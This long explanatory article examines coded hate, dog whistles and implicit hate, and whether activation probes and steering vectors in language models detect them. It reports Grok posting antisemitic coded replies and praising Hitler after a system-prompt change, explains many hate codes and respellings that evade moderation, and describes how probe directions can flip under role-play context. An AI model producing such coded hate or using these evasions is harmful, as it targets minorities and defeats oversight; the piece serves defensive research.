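# Coded Hate and Activation-Based Controls: Whether Probes and Steering Catch Harm That Depends on Context

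## Coded harm and the controls that read a model's activations

Coded hate is hostile language whose hostile meaning only some readers recognize. An example is the sentence "we need to end the cosmopolitan experiment". Many people take "cosmopolitan" to mean worldly and read the sentence as a complaint about a well-travelled elite, but a smaller audience takes the word to mean "Jewish" and reads the sentence as an attack on Jews. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023), the source of this example, presents a glossary of 340 such expressions, mostly from the United States. It calls them dog whistles because they convey one message to a general audience and another, often hateful, message to an in-group. A speaker who never said "Jewish" can always claim to have meant the word literally.

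The same ambiguity helps coded messages get past software. Mendelsohn and colleagues replaced the ordinary names of groups in hateful messages with dog whistles, then ran the messages through Perspective API, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity. The coded versions consistently scored as far less toxic than the originals.

Perspective API works on the text alone. AI developers have since begun to use controls that work on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. These controls could help with coded language because the activations might carry the hostile meaning even when the words look harmless. But developers mostly build these controls from openly harmful examples, and few researchers have tried them on dog whistles.

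### Text a model reads and text it writes

A control on harmful language can act on a model's input or its output. A social platform can run its users' posts through a language model only to classify them. A chatbot company can screen requests before the chatbot answers, as Google does with Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind Google's system, which looks for requests for help with cyberattacks.

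A chatbot can also produce coded hate itself. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies on the social network X. CBS News reported that Grok wrongly identified a woman in a screenshot as "Cindy Steinberg", accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." The last remark contains no slur, threat or mention of Jews. "Every damn time" is an ordinary expression of annoyance that becomes an antisemitic meme when it follows a Jewish surname, as Axios explained in *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that monitors antisemitism, lists the near-identical "every single time" in *Coded Hate* and warns that not all uses of it are antisemitic.

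When users asked Grok to explain the remark, it called it "a cheeky nod to the pattern-noticing meme" and said that people with surnames like Steinberg kept appearing in extreme leftist activism. In other posts it openly praised Hitler. xAI deleted several of the posts and said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X. Such a ban would be a control on the model's output.

In *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), NPR connected the outburst to a new line in Grok's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before any user's message. The line, which xAI removed the same Tuesday, told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims so long as it could substantiate them. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company later blamed a 7 July update that had restored old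 instructions for 16 hours. A bad update explains the praise of Hitler better than it explains the coded phrase. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council pointed out at the time that Grok had used "every damn time" hundreds of times and that the behaviour was not new.

### Tokens, layers and activations

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes how a language model processes text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters, and replaces each with an ID number. For example, "cat" might become 1777. A lookup table turns each ID into a list of numbers, often more than a thousand. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer revises every token's list, partly by mixing in information from other tokens. The revised lists are the activations. The model uses the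 last of them to compute a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and starts again.

The lookup table gives "cosmopolitan" the same numbers whether it comes from a cocktail menu or a political speech. The model's layers can then use context to separate the two uses. Braun gives the example "He called me an idiot, but he was just joking", where a fixed list of numbers for "idiot" would misrepresent the sentence. A list that reflects the context can avoid this. Early layers tend to capture grammar and local word sense, and later ones draw on more distant context.

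In the models behind today's chatbots, the activations at a token reflect only that token and the text before it. The activations at "idiot" therefore can't reflect the later word "joking", but those at "joking" can reflect both. In Grok's post the name Steinberg came well before "every damn time", so the activations at the end of the phrase could have carried its antisemitic sense. If the context that reveals a coded word's meaning comes after the word, a control that reads only the activations at that word will miss it.

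### Directions and probes

A list of a thousand numbers is also a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and a direction in that space can correspond to a concept. In the classic demonstration, which represented single words as lists of numbers, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a result near "queen". Researchers call this idea the linear representation hypothesis. Braun separates a weak version, in which some features of a text correspond approximately to directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all do. He considers the strong version almost certainly false. Experiments have found features that lie on curves, or that change in kind further out along a line. The weak version has considerable support for several features, including sentiment, truthfulness and refusal. Coded hostility towards a group may or may not correspond to a direction.

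A probe is a small classifier that puts the idea to work. Engineers collect texts with labels, harmful or harmless, run them through the language model and save the activations. They then fit a set of weights that separates the two groups. In the simplest case, a linear probe, the score for a new text is

score = w·x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the probe flags the text.

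Suppose a probe reads two activations instead of a thousand, with weights w = (0.8, −0.5) and bias b = −0.2. A text with activations (1.5, 0.4) scores 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the threshold is 0, the probe flags the text. The weights define a direction, and the score measures how far the text's activations lie along it.

A probe has to combine the activations of a text's many tokens. The simplest linear probe that Kramár and colleagues tested averages the scores over all tokens. Averaging dilutes a short harmful passage in a long text, so they also built a probe that picks out the highest-scoring tokens. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe at Anthropic that gives a running score while the model is writing. In training, the team averages scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one stray high score does not get a whole answer flagged. This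 is sensible for instructions on making a weapon, which run to paragraphs. But a dog whistle can be a single word, and it seems likely that such averaging would make a probe miss some of them, unless the hostile sense persists in the activations of the words that follow. Neither team tested this, and Anthropic's probe is meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

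### Steering

Steering uses a direction to change what the model does. While the model runs, software adds a multiple of the direction to the activations at one or more layers:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original list of activations, v is the direction, α sets the strength, and h' is what the next layer receives. A common way to find v is to run two sets of examples through the model, the first with the property and the second without, average the activations of each set, and subtract the second average from the first. A positive α pushes the model towards the property and a negative α pushes it away.

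In the same example, suppose harmful texts average (1.4, 0.1) and harmless ones (0.8, 0.3). Then v = (0.6, −0.2). With α = −2, the activations (1.5, 0.4) become (0.3, 0.8), and the probe's score drops from 0.8 to −0.36. Later layers compute from these altered activations, which changes the probabilities of the next words.

The steering direction depends on the two sets of examples used to compute it. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) used this formula for four concepts, including toxicity, which they steered towards to produce training material for detectors. Their toxicity examples came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset in which every text has a toxicity score. Texts at or above the 60th percentile went into one set and texts at or below the 40th into the other. The scores come from Perspective API, the service that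 rated coded hate as far less toxic than open hate. A dog whistle could therefore easily end up among the harmless examples, and using the resulting direction to steer away from toxicity would then partly steer towards coded hate.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that a direction estimated from a limited set of examples can pick up other factors that occur alongside the target concept. If nearly all the harmful examples contain slurs, v may be mostly a direction for slurs, even when the labels are right.

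### Lists, classifiers and judges

The older controls work on text. A keyword list flags any post that contains a listed term. It takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but it can't separate the ordinary and coded uses of a word like "cosmopolitan". Listing the word flags travel writing, and leaving it out lets the dog whistle through. Lists also lag behind usage. Wu and colleagues, in the September 2026 issue of Digital Hate Review, cite a study of 304 reader comments that equated Israel's actions with Nazism. Only one did so explicitly, while the others relied on irony, analogy, coded wording and visual cues.

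A text classifier such as Perspective API is a separate model that learns from labelled examples to score text for an attribute such as toxicity. It can take the surrounding words into account, but only as well as its training examples allow. A third option is to give a language model the text and written instructions for judging it. The model can draw on everything it learned in training, and the instructions can define the coded term. The drawback is the extra compute needed to run a second model on every message.

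A probe adds very little computation because the model it is attached to has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on all layers of a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate language model. Many developers therefore combine probes with language-model classifiers. In Anthropic's system, a probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a language-model classifier. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

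Probes used to be clearly less accurate than a good judge, but that gap has narrowed and in places reversed. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports a probe that caught 93.1% of harmful passages in recorded sessions with an AI agent, while a language model reading the same material caught 72.7%. The probe is more elaborate than w·x + b, with about 350,000 adjustable numbers and a running memory of the conversation. The result makes it reasonable to expect activations to hold usable information about intent. The harm was again hacking, which resembles coded hate in one respect, since the same request can be defensive or criminal, but applying the result to coded hate is still an inference from one kind of harm to another.

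### AUC and the false-positive rate

Comparisons like that one need a common measure. Suppose a moderator tests a probe on nine posts. The four harmful posts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and the five harmless ones score 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful post scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The harmful post scores higher in 18 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.90. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC does not depend on a threshold, but a working control needs one. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe catches three of the four harmful posts and wrongly flags one of the five harmless ones, so its false-positive rate (the share of harmless posts it flags) is 20%.

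Suppose the three high scorers are posts with slurs and the post at 0.3 is the sentence about the cosmopolitan experiment. Taken alone, the posts with slurs have an AUC of 1. The coded post outscores three of the five harmless ones, which gives it an AUC of 0.6, not much better than chance. The pooled AUC of 0.90 hides this difference. The moderator could lower the threshold to 0.25 to catch the coded post, but the false-positive rate would then double to 40%.

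Even much smaller false-positive rates are a burden on a large platform. A control with a 5% rate flags 50,000 of every million harmless posts. Alfano and colleagues therefore set each monitor to flag at most 5% of a set of harmless sessions before counting how much harm it caught.

### Three conditions for catching coded harm

An activation-based control can catch a coded insult only if the model has learned the coded meaning, the model represents that meaning while processing the particular text, and the control responds to that representation. Each of these can fail, and each failure needs a different fix.

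Here, a model "knows" a coded meaning if it can supply that meaning under some conditions. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave the covert meaning of a dog whistle in 8.5% of its answers when asked plainly, and in 54.3% when the prompt defined dog whistles and hinted that the term had a secret meaning. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't know the meaning. If a model does lack the meaning, perhaps because the term is newer than its training data, the remedy is newer data or an explanation of the term in the prompt, since adjusting a probe can't supply the meaning.

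A model can also have learned a coded meaning but not use it when processing a particular text. Often that is correct, since most people who write "cosmopolitan" mean worldly. When it is a mistake, it may help to give the model more context, such as earlier posts in the thread, or to read the activations at a later token or a different layer. If the original activations don't separate hostile uses of a word from innocent ones, retraining the probe on them can teach it to flag the word itself, which a keyword list could do with less computation.

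In the remaining case, the activations encode the hostile meaning, but the control misses it because its direction tracks slurs or angry tone, or because its threshold is too high. The right fix is new training examples, especially coded attacks matched with innocent uses of the same words. Simple linear probes did well on some implicit hate datasets in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025), which gives some reason for optimism.

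The concept that a direction represents can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, located a direction in Google's Gemma 3 model that separated true from false answers to simple questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. On new questions, the false answers fell on the "true" side. A direction for ethics flipped in the same way. Training on opposite-day examples made the truth direction more robust, but it still reversed for questions on the topic of a long role-play, while general science questions stayed roughly where they were. Coded hate often uses irony and in-jokes, which also invert the surface meaning of a text. Whether they flip a direction for harm is untested, but a probe fitted on isolated sentences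 could be vulnerable.

A missed post alone isn't enough to tell which condition failed. Grok could explain "every damn time" to puzzled users, but its replies don't show whether the antisemitic sense was present in its activations when it wrote the phrase, or whether it worked out an explanation only when asked.

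## How dog whistles, euphemisms and implicit hate carry a second meaning

Some kinds of coded hate are harder to recognize than others, for both people and machines. When forum users replace a slur with a company's name, a reader only needs to learn the substitution. "Cosmopolitan" is harder to interpret because whether the same sentence is hostile or innocent can depend on who says it. Other hateful posts contain no coded words and use ordinary ones to lead the reader to an ugly conclusion.

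### Message and persona

Henderson and McCready, in *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology*, explain dog whistles through the speaker's persona. A persona is the social identity a speaker projects, such as evangelical Christian or white nationalist. Listeners get from every message both some content and some evidence about the speaker's persona. Mendelsohn and colleagues built their glossary on this account and illustrate it with "cosmopolitan", from US senator Josh Hawley's 2019 attack on the "cosmopolitan elite".

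A listener first hears the literal content, a complaint about worldly people. An in-group listener also recognises the word as one that antisemites favour and infers what kind of person is speaking, which makes "Jewish" the likelier meaning. An out-group listener misses this clue about the speaker and stops at the literal meaning. The literal meaning gives the speaker deniability. This account describes how listeners reach the coded reading, but it doesn't establish what Hawley himself meant.

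Mendelsohn and colleagues call a dog whistle Type I if it signals only the speaker's persona, and Type II if it also changes what the message means. In the standard Type I example, George W. Bush said in his 2003 State of the Union address that there was "wonder-working power", a phrase from an evangelical hymn, in the goodness and faith of the American people. Most listeners heard ordinary political rhetoric, while evangelicals could recognise Bush as one of their own. The phrase isn't hateful, and neither are some of the other dog whistles in the glossary.

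Henderson and McCready's example of Type II is a 2014 radio interview in which Congressman Paul Ryan described a "tailspin of culture, in our inner cities in particular", with generations of men not working. A listener who picks up the persona hears this as a claim about Black neighbourhoods. Congresswoman Barbara Lee called the remark a "thinly veiled racial attack", and Ryan replied that it had nothing to do with race.

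The types can be hard to tell apart. Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, gives two readings of Bush's phrase. An evangelical might take it only as a sign that Bush speaks their language, or might translate it as "the power of Christ", which would change the content of the sentence. When Saul presented the paper in the United States, some Christians thought the translation was exactly right, while others thought it would make the sentence heretical.

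### When a dog whistle pays

Henderson and McCready use game theory to work out when a speaker gains from a dog whistle. Slightly rearranged, their formula for the social payoff of a message m with a listener L is

U(m, L) = Σ P(p | m) × (1 + S(p) + H(p))

P(p | m) is the probability the listener assigns to persona p after hearing message m, S(p) is how much the speaker likes being seen as p, and H(p) is how much the listener likes p. The sum is over all personas that fit the message.

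Suppose, with invented numbers, that listeners can see a politician as either an evangelical or an ordinary politician, and everyone values the ordinary persona at 0. The politician and evangelical listeners value the evangelical persona at 1, while secular listeners value it at −3. If the politician names Christ outright, both audiences are certain of the evangelical persona, and the payoffs are 3 with evangelical listeners and −1 with secular listeners, a total of 2. If the politician says something bland, both audiences put the chance of an evangelical at 5%, and the payoffs are 1.1 and 0.9, again a total of 2. If the politician says "wonder-working power", evangelical listeners become 80% sure while secular listeners stay at 5%, and the payoffs are 2.6 and 0.9, a total of 3.5.

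The gain exists only because one audience understands the phrase and the other doesn't. If secular listeners learn the phrase and also become 80% sure, their payoff drops to −0.6 and the total returns to 2. This gives speakers a reason to replace a term once outsiders understand it.

For a Type II dog whistle, the formula gains a second part, which raises its value when the listener picks the intended meaning. Unlike most words, "inner city" has a likely meaning that depends on the speaker's persona, so the listener has to work out the persona first. A language model reading a single post would have to infer the persona from the text, which may contain few clues.

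### Does a dog whistle contain a hidden message?

Saul classifies dog whistles by what their target audience notices. In an overt dog whistle, the target audience consciously recognises a message that is concealed from others. Her example is Bush's habit of saying he opposed the Dred Scott decision, the 1857 ruling that no Black person could be a US citizen. Most viewers were baffled that he thought this worth saying. But opponents of abortion often compare Dred Scott with *Roe v. Wade*, then the ruling that protected abortion rights, so they could take his statement as a promise about *Roe*. Saul thinks this may work by ordinary implication, with listeners inferring that a speaker who brings up Dred Scott must be getting at something else because everyone opposes the decision.

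A covert dog whistle works on people who don't notice it. In 1988, George H. W. Bush's presidential campaign ran an advertisement about Willie Horton, a prisoner who had assaulted a couple while on furlough from a prison in Massachusetts, where Bush's opponent, Michael Dukakis, was governor. The ad never mentioned race, but it showed a photograph of Horton, who is Black. Saul draws on research by the political scientist Tali Mendelberg, who found that more exposure to the ad made racially resentful voters more likely to favour Bush. The ad led voters to act on attitudes they already held and did not make them more resentful. After Jesse Jackson called the ad racist, the link between resentment and support for Bush began to weaken.

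Saul concludes that a covert dog whistle resembles deception in that it fails once the audience recognises the intended effect. People can also spread one unknowingly. News programmes did this when they replayed the Horton ad in reports on crime and negative campaigning. Saul calls such repetitions "amplifier dogwhistles".

Khoo (2017), in *Code words in political discourse*, denies that expressions like "inner city" have a hidden meaning. He first tests whether the phrase is ambiguous. "Smith is a funny man who is not humorous" makes sense because "funny" can also mean strange. "Smith is an inner city pastor who lives and works in the suburbs" sounds contradictory, but it wouldn't if "inner city" could also mean "poor and Black".

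Khoo also rejects the philosopher Jason Stanley's view that code words carry their racial content as a built-in background assumption. "John stopped smoking" has the built-in assumption that John used to smoke, so a speaker can't add "he never smoked" without contradiction. But a politician can say that food stamps help many inner-city families, most of whom are white. That may be false, but it isn't contradictory, so Khoo argues that "inner-city" has no built-in racial assumption.

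His own explanation relies only on ordinary inference. In The Philosophers' Magazine, he gives the example of a man who goes out in the rain without an umbrella. Listeners who believe that anyone out in that rain will get wet conclude that the man got wet, though nobody said so. Similarly, when a politician says that food stamps will help inner-city Americans, listeners who already believe that the inner city is mostly poor and Black conclude that food stamps will help poor Black people. The politician need not have intended this or even known about the stereotype.

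Khoo applies this to a 2007 experiment by the political scientist Ismail White. Participants read a made-up news story in which a congressman defended food stamps as a safety net for "African American", "inner city", "poor" or simply "American" families. Among white participants, prejudice against Black people became a significantly stronger predictor of opposition to food stamps only in the "inner city" version, and not when the story named African Americans outright. Khoo's explanation is that the phrase gives listeners deniability, because people who oppose a programme for "inner city" families can tell others, and themselves, that race has nothing to do with it.

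Saul and Khoo both place much of the harm in an utterance's effect on its audience, and they agree that the speaker need not intend that effect. They disagree about what the audience gets from the utterance. Saul thinks some dog whistles are coded messages, and that the covert ones stir up attitudes without conveying any particular claim. Khoo thinks listeners do arrive at a particular claim, but by their own reasoning. He compares even "wonder-working power" to a Southern accent, from which listeners infer something about the speaker. Saul rejects the same comparison because everyone can hear an accent.

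The *Introduction* to a journal issue on dog whistles describes how the philosopher Luca Rappuoli tries to combine the two views. He keeps Khoo's inference and explains Saul's distinction between overt and covert dog whistles by whether listeners know they hold the belief they reason from. With a covert dog whistle they don't, and once they become aware of the belief, they are less inclined to draw the conclusion. *Dogwhistles as Inferences in Interaction* (Breitholtz and Cooper, 2021) instead combines Khoo's inferences with the game theory of Henderson and McCready.

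Khoo concedes that the evidence doesn't yet rule out a simpler mechanism, in which "inner city" calls up the idea of race by association, without any reasoning. An experiment could test this by having the congressman quote the phrase in a complaint that colleagues use "inner city" to scare voters. If association is the mechanism, the quoted phrase should stir up prejudice too.

A probe that responds to the phrase itself would also flag the congressman's complaint. White's experiment suggests a harder problem, because the phrase brought out prejudice in some readers even though his congressman was defending food stamps. If Khoo is right, the sentence has no hostile meaning for the model to represent, and a control that flagged it would flag a defence of food stamps.

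### What the glossary contains

Mendelsohn and colleagues collected their 340 dog whistles from academic work, news coverage, blogs and community-edited wikis. With spelling variants and closely related terms, the entries cover more than 1,000 surface forms. Each entry lists the dog whistle's type, the persona it signals, and whether it belongs to formal politics (193 entries) or informal online speech (147), along with an explanation and at least one real example in context. The largest groups are racist (76), transphobic (73) and antisemitic (73) dog whistles.

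The type labels show how an expression relates to its target:

| Type | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity only (Type I), including 35 symbols | 87 | Triple parentheses, an antisemitic symbol |
| Concept: a policy, value, joke or other idea | 118 | "Law and order" |
| Stereotype-based name or description of a group | 98 | "Cosmopolitan", "inner city" |
| Arbitrary or sound-based name for a group | 27 | "Skype", "Yahoo" |
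| Bogeyman: a person or institution that stands for a group | 10 | George Soros |

A reader may be able to work out an unfamiliar stereotype-based term because the stereotype connects the word to the group, but nothing connects "Skype" to an ethnic group. White supremacists on the forum 4chan chose such arbitrary names to replace slurs in a campaign called Operation Google. To the people who use these euphemisms, the new word means what the slur meant. A model can only learn that meaning from text that uses or explains the term, and GPT-3 recognised arbitrary names less often than stereotype-based terms.

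A speaker at the Australian National University also distinguished codes with a well-known innocent meaning ("sense codes") from codes that look meaningless to outsiders ("nonsense codes"). The speaker argued that only sense codes can recruit new members, while nonsense codes merely help existing insiders recognise one another. Nonsense codes have few innocent uses, so a keyword list may handle them well for as long as they stay in use. "Skype" is also an arbitrary code, but a keyword list would flag the many innocent mentions of the company too.

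A text that contains a term from the glossary is not necessarily hateful. The glossary lists "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve" as antisemitic dog whistles, though Mendelsohn and colleagues stress that their main use has nothing to do with Jews. Some entries, such as the Yiddish word "goy", began within the targeted group. The examples show each term in its coded sense, without a matching set of innocent uses, so the glossary alone can't be used to measure a false-positive rate. The compilers were also outsiders to nearly all of the groups whose language they recorded, and insiders had little reason to help.

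Their test of Perspective API used 237 sentence templates that stated the hostility in plain words, so the dog whistle hid only the target. Hawley's remark about the "cosmopolitan experiment" gives a classifier much less evidence of hostility.

### Implicit hate in ordinary words

Fus-Holmedal (2025), in *Linguistic Plausible Deniability*, argues that dog whistles and generic stereotypes, which are sweeping statements about what a group is like, are both deniable forms of hostile speech. Much of what researchers call implicit hate consists of such stereotypes. They name the group openly and use no coded words, but they invite a demeaning conclusion.

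Latent Hatred, which ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues released in 2021, is a widely used English dataset of implicit hate. It consists of tweets from online hate groups and their followers. Crowdworkers first sorted tweets into explicit hate, implicit hate and neither. Expert annotators then sorted the implicit ones by what they conveyed:

- **Grievance:** resentment that a minority supposedly enjoys special treatment.
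- **Incitement:** celebration of a hate group or of the in-group's power.
- **Inferiority:** the suggestion that a group is worth less than others.
- **Irony:** sarcasm or mockery aimed at a group.
- **Stereotype:** an insulting generalisation or false claim about a group.
- **Threat:** an indirect threat to a group's safety or rights.

A seventh category covers the rest. Annotators also wrote out the implied message of the hateful tweets in plain words, so researchers can check a model's interpretation against theirs. *Cracking the Code* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the dataset with 7,100 implicitly hateful tweets and 13,291 harmless ones.

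None of the categories records whether a tweet contains a coded word. A sarcastic tweet gets the same label whether it uses a dog whistle or names its target outright. The labels therefore can't be used to measure how much of the vocabulary in Latent Hatred is coded. The category definitions suggest that the tweets convey hate mostly through ordinary words, though tweets from hate groups surely include some in-group slang.

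ToxiGen is further removed from dog whistles. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues released it in 2022, with about 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups, written by GPT-3. They gave the model lists of example sentences about one group, either all demeaning or all harmless, and had it continue each list. For part of the dataset, they also used a toxicity classifier during generation to guide GPT-3 towards statements the classifier would misjudge. Statements are normally labelled toxic or harmless according to the examples in the prompt, and human raters checked only some of them.

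Almost none of ToxiGen's toxic statements contain slurs or swear words, so it is a good test of whether a classifier depends on them. Its harmless statements mention the same groups as the toxic ones, which helps to identify classifiers that treat any mention of a minority as toxic. But ToxiGen doesn't test coded vocabulary well, because the prompts were about a named group and so the statements usually name the group too. A probe that does well on ToxiGen can recognise demeaning claims in polite language, but it could still miss every term in the glossary.

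### Six ways of encoding an insult

Wei and colleagues object that the categories in Latent Hatred follow no single principle. For example, irony is a way of speaking, while grievance is something a speaker expresses. They propose sorting implicit hate only by how the writer encodes it, and they call these ways of encoding codetypes.

They began with lists of Chinese rhetorical devices and of ways in which new internet words form. They kept the 43 that had an entry in Chinese Wikipedia, then dropped those without an English equivalent and those whose descriptions were nearly identical. This left ten. Three annotators sorted 200 samples from ToxiCN, a dataset of posts from two Chinese platforms, into the ten types or "none". Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.43. A fourth annotator helped to settle the difficult cases. The six most frequent types covered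 about 80% of the samples:

- **Abbreviation:** a shortened form, such as "WPWW" for "White Pride World Wide".
- **Metaphor:** a comparison with an animal or other object, such as calling a fat woman a whale.
- **Irony:** praise that means the opposite, such as "little fairy", now a misogynistic term on the Chinese internet.
- **Pun:** a word that sounds like an insult, such as an innocuous Chinese phrase pronounced almost like the word for "bitch".
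- **Idiom:** a colloquial or dialect expression, such as a disrespectful Hong Kong term for gay men.
- **Argot:** the jargon of a particular community, such as "getting greened" for being cheated on.

Only some of these codetypes hide their meaning from outsiders, as abbreviations, puns and argot often do. Readers don't need inside knowledge to understand that "whale" is an insult, and the Hong Kong term is closer to a mild slur than to a code. Wei and colleagues note that a codetype does not by itself indicate hate. "Getting greened", for example, isn't hateful in itself. The classification is also less firm than the six definitions suggest, because the annotators often disagreed and looked at only 200 Chinese posts. The researchers also applied the six types to two English datasets, including Latent Hatred, but did not count how often each type occurs there.

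### Where the harm lies

A score on "implicit hate" can therefore reflect several abilities. The table below sorts the forms by where a reader has to look for the harm. Some expressions belong in more than one row. For example, triple parentheses around a name have a fixed meaning that a reader can look up, but they also identify the writer as an antisemite, unless the writer is quoting or mocking one.

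| Where the harm lies | Forms | Example | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word | Euphemisms, arbitrary and sound-based names, abbreviations, many symbols | A company's name in place of a slur | The meaning of the term |
| The sentence | Stereotypes, claims of inferiority, indirect threats, demeaning metaphors | A polite claim that a named group lives off other people's taxes | The conclusion the sentence invites |
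| The conversation | Irony, memes and stock replies | "Every damn time" after a Jewish surname | The earlier messages |
| The identity of speaker and audience | Type I dog whistles, stereotype-based dog whistles, bogeymen | "Cosmopolitan", "inner city" | Who is speaking, to whom, and what the listeners already believe |

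## How coded terms change when platforms remove them

A glossary records coded language as it was when the compilers wrote it down, but users keep changing that language. Typically, members of a forum coin a term and repeat it among themselves until outsiders notice. A platform may then remove posts containing the term, or journalists may explain it to the public. Users can respond by replacing or altering the term, or they can keep using it while it passes into ordinary speech.

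Exposure alone can make a dog whistle less useful, as it did with the Willie Horton advertisement, which depended on viewers not noticing its appeal to race. Exposure does less against a code that its audience already understands. If a newspaper explains that forum members use "Skypes" to mean Jews, the members can still use the word with one another, but they can no longer hide its meaning from outsiders who have read the article.

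### New spellings, new words and new meanings

Users can respell a word, as in "#anarexia" for "#anorexia", or invent one, such as "gorillion", an imaginary number that Holocaust deniers use to mock the figure of six million murdered Jews. They can also give a hostile meaning to an existing word or symbol. VOX-Pol's *Hate in Small Portions* (2026) describes a video that a local politician from Germany's far-right AfD party shared in February 2026. The video's text asked whether "an Austrian painter" had been right that elites drink children's blood, and it attached a juice-box emoji to the word "elite". In English, "juice" sounds like "Jews".

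A control trained on older text is most likely to miss a new meaning for an old word. Respellings are easier to catch because they usually resemble the original, and language models have read many misspellings. Invented words are also easier to catch because they have no history of harmless use, and moderators can watch for their sudden appearance. But a control may have learned from many ordinary uses that "Skype" is harmless, and the spelling stays the same when the word takes on a new meaning.

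An experiment on algospeak supports part of this argument. Algospeak is the altered spellings, emoji and substitute words that users adopt to avoid automated moderation, such as "unalive" for "die". For *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) wrote 20 short false statements about COVID-19, altered one to five words in each using seven kinds of alteration, and asked seven language models whether each statement was misinformation. When they used existing words as code words, six of the models missed half the statements with fewer than three replacements. For the seventh, GPT-4o-mini, the paper gives both 2.7 and 3.7 replacements. When they instead respelled words into non-words, six of the seven models still caught most statements with five altered words.

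The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers replaced the most telling words first, so a statement with three code words may contain little recognisable misinformation. Real code words also stay in use long enough for a model to learn some of them. The experiment included no invented words like "gorillion", so the claim that new meanings are harder to catch than new words is based only on reasoning.

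In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) compiled a lexicon of 19 English words that gained a hostile sense while keeping their innocent one, including "snowflake", "curry" and "karen". They started with 21,263 entries from nine lists of offensive terms. They kept words that had both neutral and derogatory definitions in Wiktionary and appeared in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 as well as online posts from 2001 to 2024. Further filtering left 522 words, which two language models judged once as an early-20th-century linguist and once as a modern one. A word became a candidate if the verdicts differed between the two roles.

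Repeated runs of the same model agreed on only about 20% of the words they picked out, and runs of different models agreed on about 5%. The researchers therefore pooled ten runs per model, kept the 23 words that appeared in both pools, and removed four by hand. The remaining 19 words are checked examples and don't measure how many words have changed.

All 19 words moved from neutral to hostile. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, because newspapers rarely printed insults. "Swine" was an insult long before 1964. Most English speakers also understand "snowflake" and "karen" as insults, so these words are poor examples of secret codes. They are more useful for checking whether a control wrongly flags harmless uses, such as "snowflake" in a weather report.

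### Operation Google

Operation Google, a 4chan campaign to replace slurs with company names, gave those names new meanings in a single day. Google had just announced machine-learning technology against trolling, and on 22 September 2016 a thread on /pol/, the site's politics board, proposed to "poison" such tools. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016) found that "google" appeared on the board that day at more than five times its normal rate, and "Skype" at almost double. Use of the slurs that these words stood for did not noticeably change. Posters on /pol/ used the code words in addition to the slurs, and the code words later became part of the board's vocabulary.

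In *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017) looked for the same words on Twitter. They collected about a quarter of a million unique English tweets, posted from 23 September 2016 onward, that contained terms such as "Google", "Skype" and "Skittle". Hateful use peaked around 4 October. They labelled 1,048 tweets as hateful and 951 as benign, then trained a simple classifier based only on which common words each tweet contained. It caught 83% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 25% of the benign ones.

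Since every tweet contained a code word, the classifier had to rely largely on the surrounding words. The strongest clues included "#MAGA", "#ALTRIGHT", "gas" and triple parentheses. The hashtags were tied to the politics of that autumn, so a classifier that depends on them could fail when political topics change, even if the code words stay the same.

Some of the benign tweets used the words in their coded sense. One told a racist user that people now knew what "googles" and "skypes" meant and that the account wouldn't last. Magu and colleagues labelled it benign because it defended the targets. A probe trained only to recognise the coded sense would flag this tweet along with the attacks.

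The researchers also looked for new terms among the users who posted the most coded hate and found none. Public attention therefore didn't lead users to replace the old terms, at least within the few weeks studied. In 2018, Magu and Luo published a method for finding code words using networks of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words.

### Altered hashtags on Instagram

The best-measured case of change after a ban concerns eating disorders, not hate. Around April 2012, Instagram banned several hashtags that promoted them. Chancellor and colleagues collected posts from before and after the ban for a 2016 study, and Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues analysed them further in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017). Users had produced 672 respellings of 17 hashtags that Instagram had banned or restricted. Of 2.4 million posts that contained an original tag or a respelling,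 51% contained only respellings.

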